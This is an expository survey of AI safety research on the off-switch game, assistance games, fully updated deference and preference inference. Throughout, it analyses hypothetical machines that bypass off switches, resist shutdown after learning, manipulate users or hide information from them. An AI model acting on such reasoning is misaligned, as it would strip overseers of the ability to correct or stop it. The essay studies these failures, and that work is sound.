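Even a perfectly rational human can make bad decisions without enough information. The original game avoids this problem by assuming that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human is still rational, both players still want the same thing, and the machine still loses nothing by asking. The paper finds that the best policy can nevertheless require the machine to bypass the off switch.

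In one of their examples, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files from its owner's computer. The owner knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type, but the owner does not. All four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code is worth:

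| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. If the owner has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Overall, always asking is worth 1.

Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Modern code is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, because the owner refuses it on version 1.0 and agrees to it on version 2.0. The overall value is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the owner would have blocked because she could not distinguish it from the modern code that crashes her computer.

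If the assistant told her which type of code it has, she could make the right decision in all four cases, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. But when it can communicate only part of what it has observed, more communication can lead it to defer less. They construct games in which allowing the machine one additional message changes the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

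Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the owner knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best by always asking. If she knows the full number, it does best by running one type of code without asking. In general, the machine can always defer if the human has all the information it has, and it need never defer if it has all of hers. When each has information the other lacks, there is no simple rule.

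The machine's policy in these games is by definition the best one for the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues note that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. A machine that bypasses the switch to maximise it could then do harm. They leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples. Their analysis also raises a more practical concern about a human who does not consider why the machine is asking. Better information can sometimes lead such a person to worse decisions, which could give the machine an incentive to keep them less informed.

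### When the machine can influence the request

A machine might also change what the human asks for. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, allow for this by dropping the original game's short list of moves. Their machine makes one decision before the human's request and another after it, either of which could be almost anything, and the human may follow any rule for requesting shutdown. Their Proposition 18 gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a machine in an assistance game to shut down whenever it should:

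1. The machine can work out the human's preferences from what it observes.
2. The machine's decision determines whether it shuts down. This can fail if, for example, it has created other agents that keep running.
3. The human never requests shutdown when letting the machine continue would be better.
4. Apart from the preferences themselves, the machine observes everything that the human's request depends on.

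The proposition guarantees what Carey and Everitt call *shutdown alignment*, which means shutting down whenever the human would be better off for it, given what the human knows. A shutdown-aligned machine need not be obedient. A machine that meets the first and fourth conditions knows everything relevant that the human knows, so by Garber and colleagues' result it never needs to defer to anyone to make good decisions about shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned machine will obey appropriate requests under certain conditions. However, one of these is that the machine cannot rule out that shutdown is the better option, which is hard to combine with already knowing what the human wants.

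Their example is a chatbot that manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down whenever the user really wants it to, so it is shutdown-aligned, but the user has no control over it. If the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would fail them every time.

Assistance games can reward this kind of behaviour. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person wants one of three things, and the machine scores higher if it manipulates them and then correctly decodes their distorted report. If it is wrong about how the manipulation affects the report, its expected score is −2/3. A machine that left the person alone and did what they asked would score 2/3 either way.

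## What if the machine finishes learning, or learns from a faulty model?

In an assistance game, a machine has reason to defer to people because they know things about their preferences that it does not. That reason weakens as the machine learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine that has learned all it can about its objective has no further reason to defer, and one that expects to reach that point may resist correction long before it does.

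MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, disagree mainly about this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains MIRI's argument and includes a short exchange about it between Russell and Yudkowsky.

### Learning first, then acting

In Astral Codex Ten's example, a machine assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine can now rule out blue paperclips, but it still has to choose between the other two.

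Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one −0.2, because it wastes material. Making red paperclips, yellow staples or an equal mixture then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the machine lets the programmer switch it off, people will make the right product themselves, since they know which one they want, but they are less efficient than the machine, so the result is worth 0.7. Shutdown is still better than acting now, and its advantage grows with the number of possibilities. With ten equally likely products, acting now is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08, while shutdown is still worth 0.7.

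Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning but points out that the machine could instead avoid shutdown, find out which product people want, and then make it. If the delay reduces the value by 0.05, this option is worth 0.95. By the machine's estimate, learning first is therefore better than shutdown (0.7), which is better than acting now (0.4).

Making the machine more uncertain does little to change this ranking, because the machine expects to resolve the uncertainty. The ranking depends on the machine's advantage over people at the job (0.3 here), how much value is lost through learning, and how reliably the machine learns. Shutdown would be the best option if learning lost more than 0.3 in value, or if the machine expected to identify the right product less than about 79 per cent of the time. By this reasoning, the machine should let people switch it off only if it learns slowly or inaccurately.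 This is the wrong way round for safety, since people most need an off switch on a highly capable machine.

The original off-switch game leaves out the option of learning first, because the human's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information. The machine prefers shutdown to acting now only because it believes people act on their real preferences, and if they do, it can learn those preferences by watching them. A designer might try to rule out learning in practice by making the machine believe that no observation could settle what people want. But if the machine believed people's actions revealed nothing, it would have no reason to leave the decision to them, and it would behave as if its average reward were certain.

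The online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* therefore argues that the amount a machine expects to learn makes it cautious, rather than its uncertainty as such. A machine with eight equally likely hypotheses has three bits of uncertainty, which means that three yes-or-no answers would be enough to find the true one. It can't expect to gain more than three bits about them over its lifetime, so the amount it expects to gain each day must eventually approach zero, even if some of its uncertainty never goes away.

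To keep deferring when people reached for the switch, the machine would have to believe that its own reasoning would reach the wrong conclusion even after taking their alarm into account. This belief is strange because a reasoner that discovers a mistake ordinarily corrects it and carries on. Yudkowsky compares it to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Yudkowsky offers the comparison only as a direction for research.

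### When the machine learns the wrong objective

If the machine works out what people want and provides it, its refusal to shut down may do little harm. The refusal may do more harm if people want the metal for bicycles but the machine's prior includes only paperclips and staples.

| Option | Value the machine expects | True value if people want one of the two remaining products | True value if people want bicycles |
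|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.4 | 0.4 on average | −0.2 |
| Shut down | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Learn first, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.25 |

The machine's expectations are the same in both cases. It even expects people to make paperclips or staples after switching it off, because it has no hypothesis under which they would make anything else. It therefore chooses to start by finding out whether people prefer paperclips or staples.

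Astral Codex Ten gives an extreme version of the example, in which the machine is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure of the colour. When they try to shut it down, it asks their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Real errors could be much smaller, but a machine whose final objective was only 1 per cent wrong would still have no reason to let people fix the error.

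More evidence does not solve this problem. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* distinguishes learning about the world from having a rule that uses that knowledge to determine what the machine should maximise. Even a capable machine with a bad objective will learn about people, because the knowledge would help it deceive them. The hard part is the rule, which the designers have to supply. If they get it wrong, the machine will resist changes to the rule for the same reason a standard-model machine resists changes to its objective.

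### A plus sign instead of a minus sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which presents research supported by MIRI, uses a series of small games to show how an ordinary programming error can have this effect. In the first game, a robot chooses between a cautious action that is always worth 1 to a person and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the robot which action to take.

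The robot doesn't know θ, and in nine cases out of ten it has the correct formula. In the tenth, a sign error makes it calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This value is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't change its choice, and neither would inferring θ correctly from the person's order.

| Robot's formula | θ | Probability | Robot's action | True value |
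|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Cautious | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 |

The last row lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and the other three rows together add only 1.45. The person therefore loses 1.05 on average, and no way of giving orders can make the game worth playing.

Next, Carey adds an off switch that the person can use after the robot has set out on the risky path. If the robot decides whether to obey, the switch doesn't stop the faulty robot, which expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down.

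The result changes if the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told. The person can then always order the cautious action, and order a shutdown if the robot sets out on the risky path anyway. A working robot obeys the first order, for a value of 1. A faulty robot ignores it and has to shut down, for a value of 0. The game's expected value is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

But this works only if the robot has to pass through a point where the person can stop it. When Carey adds a path around that point, the faulty robot takes it, which brings back the 5 per cent chance of losing 50. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off, so the game is worth nothing. If the reward for shutting down instead equals what the robot expects from carrying on, the result depends on trivial details. When the detour is slightly worse for the robot, it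 stays where the person can stop it and the game is worth 0.9. But if the detour brings a tiny gain, perhaps because the robot can reuse parts of the switch, the game has a negative value again.

None of this contradicts the theorems about deference and obedience, which assume that the machine reasons from a correct model, but the games show how much depends on that assumption. The 10 per cent error rate is an illustration, not an estimate. With the same payoffs, the first game would be worth playing only if fewer than about 6 per cent of robots had the error. The rate would have to be below about 2 per cent for the robot to do better than a simple device that always took the cautious action.

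In 2019, OpenAI researchers training a language model on human ratings accidentally reversed the sign of its reward. The model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had marked lowest. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

A machine could check its own model, but a fault in the model may also make the check unreliable. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey its first orders and test whether its model can explain them. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a better action from a worse one. It sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always carries out the worse version. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then ignore every order to shut down.

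Carey wants a shutdown module small enough for programmers to verify rigorously. It would have to override the rest of the system even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions were wrong. The system must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks designers could meet these requirements within an assistance game, but the paper does not show how. The paper's games give good reason to want a safeguard that does not depend on the machine's model of human preferences, but they also show why the machine might work around one.

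### Does a machine with the right objective need correction?

Some researchers accept that the machine will eventually stop deferring, and see no problem if it has learned the right objective. In *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one contributor calls such a machine "aligned but not corrigible". The objective need not be perfect. A household robot can be useful without knowing the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

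Yudkowsky agrees that a perfect rule for learning preferences would produce a machine that people could safely leave in charge, which MIRI calls a *sovereign* AI. But a sovereign would not let people switch it off or edit its rule, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent. Assuming a perfect rule leaves out the main case in which people need an off switch, which is when the learning has gone wrong.

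Even a machine that knew people's preferences perfectly could lack other facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that it might choose an action that a person knows would be disastrous. Such a machine would still have reason to listen to warnings, but this does not protect people from a machine that has learned their preferences incorrectly.

Russell also challenges the option of learning first. In the off-switch game, the machine does best to announce its plan and let the human veto it, unless it is already certain what the human will decide. "Do nothing and keep observing" is also a plan. Russell sees no problem with it if it is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, such as by blocking a railway line, the machine should let people stop it.

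Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be well before it is certain. If it can foresee that point, it will protect itself now so that it can act later. Russell's argument is correct within the off-switch game, where the human never makes a mistake and the machine can learn only from the human. It does not apply to a machine that can learn in other ways and expects to do the job better than people would.

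It does, however, show that the example's figures leave out how people feel about a machine that refuses to shut down. If people would lose 0.3 by being overruled, learning first is worth only 0.65, and the machine should accept shutdown after all. But the machine can account for that loss only if one of its hypotheses is that people care about being obeyed.

### Could a broader prior catch the mistake?

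Russell's main reply is that MIRI's example describes a badly designed machine. The machine is "100% certain of a very bad U", where U is its utility function. That could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours. With a broader prior, people's alarm would be evidence that the machine had misunderstood them.

Suppose a machine's prior gives a 1 per cent probability to "people want something else", and the machine proposes red paperclips after learning all it can about colours. People who want red paperclips would reach for the off switch 1 per cent of the time, by mistake, while people who want something else would reach for it 99 per cent of the time. If people reach for the switch, the probability that they want something else rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If they reach for it again independently, it rises to 99 per cent.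 If the prior had given "something else" a probability of zero, the machine would have to treat every objection as a mistake.

This is a strong reply to the paperclip story. It also fits the advice of Milli and colleagues to give a robot too many features rather than too few. But although a broader prior helps the machine make the right product, it does not restore the machine's willingness to let people switch it off. Once the machine suspects that people want something else, it may still do best to avoid shutdown, find out what they want and provide it.

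A label such as "something else" is also hard to use. To update on people's alarm, the machine needs an estimate of how likely people with unlisted preferences would be to raise it, which the example supplied by assumption. To act on the result, the machine also needs information about what those people would want instead, which the example left out.

Russell adds that a slightly incomplete prior need not be a disaster. If it excludes the true utility function but includes one that gives people at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than they would be by their own efforts. That is true, but an objective can look almost right and still produce a terrible result. The machine in the earlier example divided a budget of 100 between two goods, with a true value of ln x + ln y. If its objective is 0.51 ln x + 0.49 ln y, it chooses 51 and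 49, and the loss is only 0.0004. If its objective leaves out y, the loss has no limit. Russell's condition concerns the result for people, so the designers would have to know which errors in the objective were harmless.

### Could the machine learn only to accept correction?

A more modest plan is to teach the machine a narrow set of preferences about how it should treat people. People want it to stop when told, answer questions honestly and leave them able to change their minds. These preferences are easier to state than everything people value, and a machine might learn them well before it understood the rest. It would then have a reason to accept shutdown even when it had nothing left to learn.

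This plan also works if a machine's broader picture of human preferences is wrong, as long as the narrow part is right. But if obedience is only one preference among many, others can outweigh it. In the office-supplies example, the machine gains 0.25 by learning first instead of accepting shutdown, so it accepts shutdown only if it believes overruling people would harm them by more than that. A more capable machine might expect a much larger gain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) avoids this by giving shutdown commands strict priority, so no gain on another task, however large, can outweigh them.

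A machine that always obeys shutdown orders may still find ways to avoid being given one. Carey and Everitt call people *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever letting the machine continue would do more harm than good on average. They point out that even a machine that keeps people vigilant and obeys them could make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down is never worthwhile. It could also manipulate people in other ways, as long as it did enough good to make up for it. The narrow preferences therefore have to cover how the machine affects people's choices as well as how it responds to their orders.

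Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, goes further in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, arguing that the only safe design for a very capable AI is one that defers entirely to its operators and has no views of its own about how the world should be. Harms expects even good values to become distorted as an AI repeatedly improves itself. On this view, deference should be the machine's goal, rather than something it works out from uncertainty about what people want.

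### Does the proposal only restate the problem?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects to the proposal as a whole. Designers can't write down a good objective, so Russell suggests they write down a rule by which the machine will learn one. Ngo calls this "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal" and regards the machine's uncertainty as a distraction. Ngo describes such a move as a *wrong-way reduction*, which replaces a problem with one at least as hard.

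Neth makes a similar point about the off-switch game. The game is appealing because the machine will defer to people even if designers get the reward function wrong. But when people's answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human and the machine both know the prior, but acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice.

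Russell answered the same charge in Astral Codex Ten with an analogy. A person asked to find the square root of a trillion-digit number could write down a method for calculating square roots and prove that it works, and nobody would say they had only moved the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them. But he says that nobody knows such a rule, and that any rule someone states in English will be either too vague to mean anything or fatal.

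The analogy shows that replacing an answer with a method can be progress, so Ngo's charge is too strong as a general principle. But while anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, there is no similar test of whether a machine has learned what people want. People can say whether they like a result, but by then the machine has acted, and they may not notice everything that is wrong. Until someone supplies a method and a proof, an assistance game is a precise statement of the problem more than a solution. It is still useful because researchers can use it to work out which assumptions make a machine defer, as in Carey's games.

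MIRI also doubts that anyone could install such a rule in a modern AI system. Developers train neural networks by rewarding good results, and have no obvious place to insert a prior over human preferences. Russell replies that this is a limitation of deep learning, rather than of AI in general. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero combine a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves, and future systems might also have parts that engineers program directly. Yudkowsky accepts that such programs pursue clear goals in artificial worlds like a Go board. He argues that in the real world, however, engineers can reward a machine for what a webcam shows but don't know how to make it care about the actual paperclips in front of the camera.

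### Containing the truth and writing it down

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that people could no longer correct. That question matters more in some of their disputes than in others.

Yudkowsky has the better argument that a machine that had finished learning would no longer accept shutdown, and his argument holds whether or not the prior contains the truth. A machine that expects to do better than people has no reason to let them stop it, unless it has a preference for obedience or a rule that enforces it. Russell's claim that refusing shutdown would be harmless depends on the prior. If the prior includes people's real preferences, or something that would lead to nearly the same result, and the machine interprets the evidence correctly, it should end up doing roughly what they want.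 If not, its refusal to shut down could be disastrous.

Carey, Neth and Ngo are more concerned with whether anyone can write such a prior and program it without serious errors. Russell could be right about a machine with a good prior even if nobody knew how to build one. Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that a machine is beneficial. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, lead to interesting guarantees that may not apply to real machines, while weaker assumptions would cover more machines but guarantee little.

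Designers could easily define a prior that includes any preferences a computer could represent. They would treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what people want and give each some probability, with more for shorter programs. But no computer could update this prior exactly, and every approximation could introduce errors like those Carey describes. The designers would also have to specify how people with each set of preferences would behave, and a mistake there could lead the machine to the wrong objective even if its prior included the right one.

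## Can preferences be inferred from what people do?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how well they pursue it. Designers therefore cannot avoid specifying how behaviour reflects preferences just by having the machine watch people for longer.

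### A chess player who loses

Suppose a machine watches a chess player choose a losing move over one that wins and one that draws. The obvious explanation is that the player wants to win and plays badly, but a strong player who wanted to lose would have made the same move.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation of behaviour is then a pair, one reward function and one planner. At least four pairs predict the losing move:

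| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Picks the worst move for that goal |
| To lose | Picks the best move for that goal |
| Nothing in particular | Makes this move whatever the goal |
| To make exactly this move | Picks the best move for that goal |

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The one-line proof is that a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is, as in the third row.

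Watching for longer does not help, because the theorem holds even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. If the player says "I wanted to win", that statement is also behaviour, and someone who was losing on purpose might say it too.

Under the usual assumption that people are noisily rational, the machine can distinguish between the first two rows. Suppose the three moves are worth 1, 0 and −1 to someone who wants to win, and the reverse to someone who wants to lose. With β = 1, the first person makes the losing move 9 per cent of the time and the second 67 per cent. Each losing move therefore favours "wants to lose" by about 7.4 to 1, and three in a row favour it by about 400 to 1. But the formula for noisy rationality depends only on β multiplied by the value of the move, so a player who wants to win and has a β of −1 behaves exactly like one who wants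 to lose and has a β of 1. The machine reaches its conclusion only because its designers assumed that β is positive. It would also conclude that a beginner who kept falling into the same trap wanted to lose, just as it would conclude that a designer who repeated a mistake intended it.

If the machine makes no assumption about the planner, it cannot act safely either. Suppose it has to make the next move on the player's behalf. If the player wants to lose, playing to win could fall 2 short of the best possible reward. Playing for a draw falls 1 short, whether the player wants to win or lose. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

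### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A standard measure of an explanation's simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this measure favours the wrong explanations of human behaviour.

Any pair that explains a person's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour. The explanations in the last two rows of the table contain little else. A program can list what the person does and add a line stating that the person wants nothing, or wants to do exactly that. A realistic explanation also has to separate preferences from mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic explanation of their behaviour would have to include the size of this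 effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation that is 100 bits longer than another starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. Because both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, no observation of it can change this ratio.

The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal evidence, such as differences between American and Indian explanations of the same actions, and program length also depends on the programming language. Their point about reversed preferences is more secure. Putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner reverses the preferences and adds only a few symbols, so simplicity gives a machine little reason to choose a person's real preferences over their exact opposite.

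### Stating the assumptions openly

People infer each other's preferences every day, and they often agree about what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Designers could try to find a small set of these assumptions and build them into an AI. "Chess players usually want to win" would be enough for the example above.

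Economists already infer preferences from what people do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a model of serving in which the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Fixing the reward makes it easier to infer what the server believes. When the reward is unknown, economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities.

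How much a machine can learn depends heavily on what its designers assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the machine assumes only that the person's average shortfall eventually disappears, it can learn which action the person likes best in each situation but nothing general about how the person ranks the others. If it assumes the person is noisily rational, it can bound its error on the whole reward function. But a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, and someone who is still learning does not.

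Designers can also choose assumptions that leave the machine uncertain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that attention is costly, so people sensibly act before they know everything. Its method produces a set of possible utility functions and attention costs. This suits Russell's proposal better than a single estimate, because the machine still has a reason to ask people what they prefer.

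*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together from the choices that language models make in repeated games. It allows for errors such as short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating earlier choices, and occasional lapses. The designers specified which kinds of error were possible, so this does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method could still attribute an error of some other kind to preferences.

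A machine can also infer some values from other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. An observer can infer that Miriam values being vaccinated, and from this that Miriam does not want the flu. An observer can likewise infer that a stranger would rather not be stung by a scorpion, without ever seeing the stranger meet one. The paper considers this good for safety, since a machine could work out how people feel about a catastrophe that has never happened. The method is useful for situations in which nobody has been observed, but it assumes that people choose sensible means to their ends. Without that assumption, getting the shot would also be consistent with wanting the flu and always choosing the wrong means.

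### How small an error can mislead

Even a reasonable assumption about human choice will be slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much this matters by measuring the distance between the learned and true reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of unrelated reward functions have a distance close to 0.5.

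They proved that if the machine is wrong by any amount about how much a person discounts the future, the distance can reach about 0.5. The result covers three common models of people: those who choose perfectly, those who are noisily rational, and those who maximise reward while keeping their behaviour as random as they can.

A loan shows how this can happen. Suppose a person who values next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's can borrow 950 now and repay 1,000 next year. The money cancels out, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, but the paperwork is worth −5 to the person. The whole deal is therefore worth −5, and the person usually declines. Suppose the machine can work out this total from how often the person declines, but assumes a discount factor of 96 per cent. It then values the money at 950 − 960 = −10 and infers that the person enjoys the paperwork, valuing it at +5. If the loan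 were ten times larger, the same error would lead the machine to infer a value of +95.

The general proof uses the same kind of cancellation. If r is a person's reward function and γ is the discount factor, then for any function h of the situation, the reward function

r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

leads to the same choices as r. It adds a gain on entering a situation and a charge on leaving it, which cancel out at the person's own discount factor. At a slightly different discount factor they leave a remainder, and since h can be as large as anyone likes, the remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

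Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors about how the person's actions affect the world. They also showed that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can mislead the machine badly, which matters because a machine has to estimate behaviour from a limited sample. By contrast, using the wrong positive value of β doesn't change the ranking of policies, however large the error, because it only rescales the inferred rewards (doubling β halves them).

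These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to produce them. In the loan example, a machine designed to account for how few people enjoy paperwork would treat an error in its discount factor as the more likely explanation. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange reward functions might help, but designers would have to be careful not to rule out the true one.

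Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too constructed small biases that cause very large errors, but the biases had to occur at exactly the actions in the machine's data. They also proved that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the error in the model of the human, so improving the model lowers the limit. Roughly, the condition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. But in their experiments, which included people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

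Skalse and Abate object that a small error in the parameters can still be disastrous. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for winning are numerically close, but the first makes a machine try to win and the second makes it try to lose. Their measure is more relevant to a machine that will act on what it learns, while the experiments by Hong and colleagues are better evidence about ordinary cases. Designers can expect better models of people to help, but a nearly correct model may still be unsafe.

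Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) support the second point. Treating an irrational person as noisily rational damaged the machine's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. A machine that assumes the person saw both will infer that the person values the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one, or more.

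*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that when people are slightly mistaken, the reward function the machine learns carries over to new environments about as well as their own behaviour would. But this result assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the behaviour. That assumption fails for the borrower, whose behaviour seems to show a love of paperwork.

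### Combining different kinds of evidence

Even with a perfect model of how people choose, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that, under the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless if the machine uses what it learned in the same environment. The ambiguity can cause mistakes when the machine moves to a new environment. Watching people in several environments reduces it.

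Asking people different kinds of questions helps too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible reward functions more than demonstrations or corrections. Watching someone drive to work shows which route they prefer from their home, but not whether they would rather live somewhere else. A comparison can cover any two journeys, including ones with different starting points.

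The machine still needs a model of how people answer questions, but the loan example shows why a second source of evidence is useful. If the machine asked the borrower directly about the paperwork, the answer would not depend on the discount factor, and the conflict between that answer and what the machine had inferred from the borrower's behavior would show that one of the machine's assumptions was wrong. A second source is less useful if the same bias affects both.

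### When the machine controls what people see

A machine that helps people also affects what they see, and therefore the choices it learns from. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. They asked whether an ideal assistant, which shares the person's goals completely, would ever hide information. They define this *observation interference* as choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

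Sometimes the assistant should reveal more. In one example, it installs software on a remote computer and succeeds half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 to the person if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a message about the outcome, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a message, the person runs it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns on the error messages.

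But Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for an ideal assistant to hide information:

- *To share what it knows.* A person wants to install one of several versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the person's other software. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If two of six versions are compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list succeeds one time in three. If the assistant removes the other four, the person always succeeds.
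- *To learn what the person wants.* A person is choosing between two computers, neither of which specialises in graphics processing. The assistant makes one look as if it does and watches which one the person picks. It can use the answer later, when it has to make a similar choice on the person's behalf.
- *To prevent mistakes.* One of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better.

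The third case depends on how noisily rational people make errors. After reading the summary, the person values the better setting at 4 on average and, with β = 1, chooses it 98 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. After reading the manual, the person chooses correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. The expected value is then 3.86, so the assistant withholds the manual. The small gain from withholding it comes entirely from the assumed pattern of errors, and a real person might read the manual and choose correctly.

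Hiding the incompatible versions is harmless if the person knows what the assistant is doing, because they can then learn from the shortened list which versions will work, which the full list did not show. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides no information from a person who knows that policy. They also prove that the assistant never needs to remove items from the list, or do anything similar, if it can send the person unlimited free messages or has no private information. These guarantees assume that the person responds optimally, so they do not cover the third case. Real messages also take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

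In a simulation, a person chose among five products whose value depended on two scores. The person could see one score for each product, and the assistant could see the other score for some of them. When the assistant could see no scores, hiding products from the person only made the result worse. When it could see some and the person chose almost at random, the best result came from hiding four of the five products, which meant the assistant made the choice.

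All of these assistants have the same objective as the person. An assistant with the wrong objective could shorten a list in the same way to steer the person towards a bad choice, and the person might see no difference. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could notify users when hiding something and let them override it.

### When the machine can change what people want

Russell, in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, describes a deeper problem with social media feeds that maximise clicks, which is that they can get more clicks by "modifying people to be more predictable" as well as by learning what people want. The software can do this without understanding persuasion, just by finding that certain sequences of posts lead to more clicks later.

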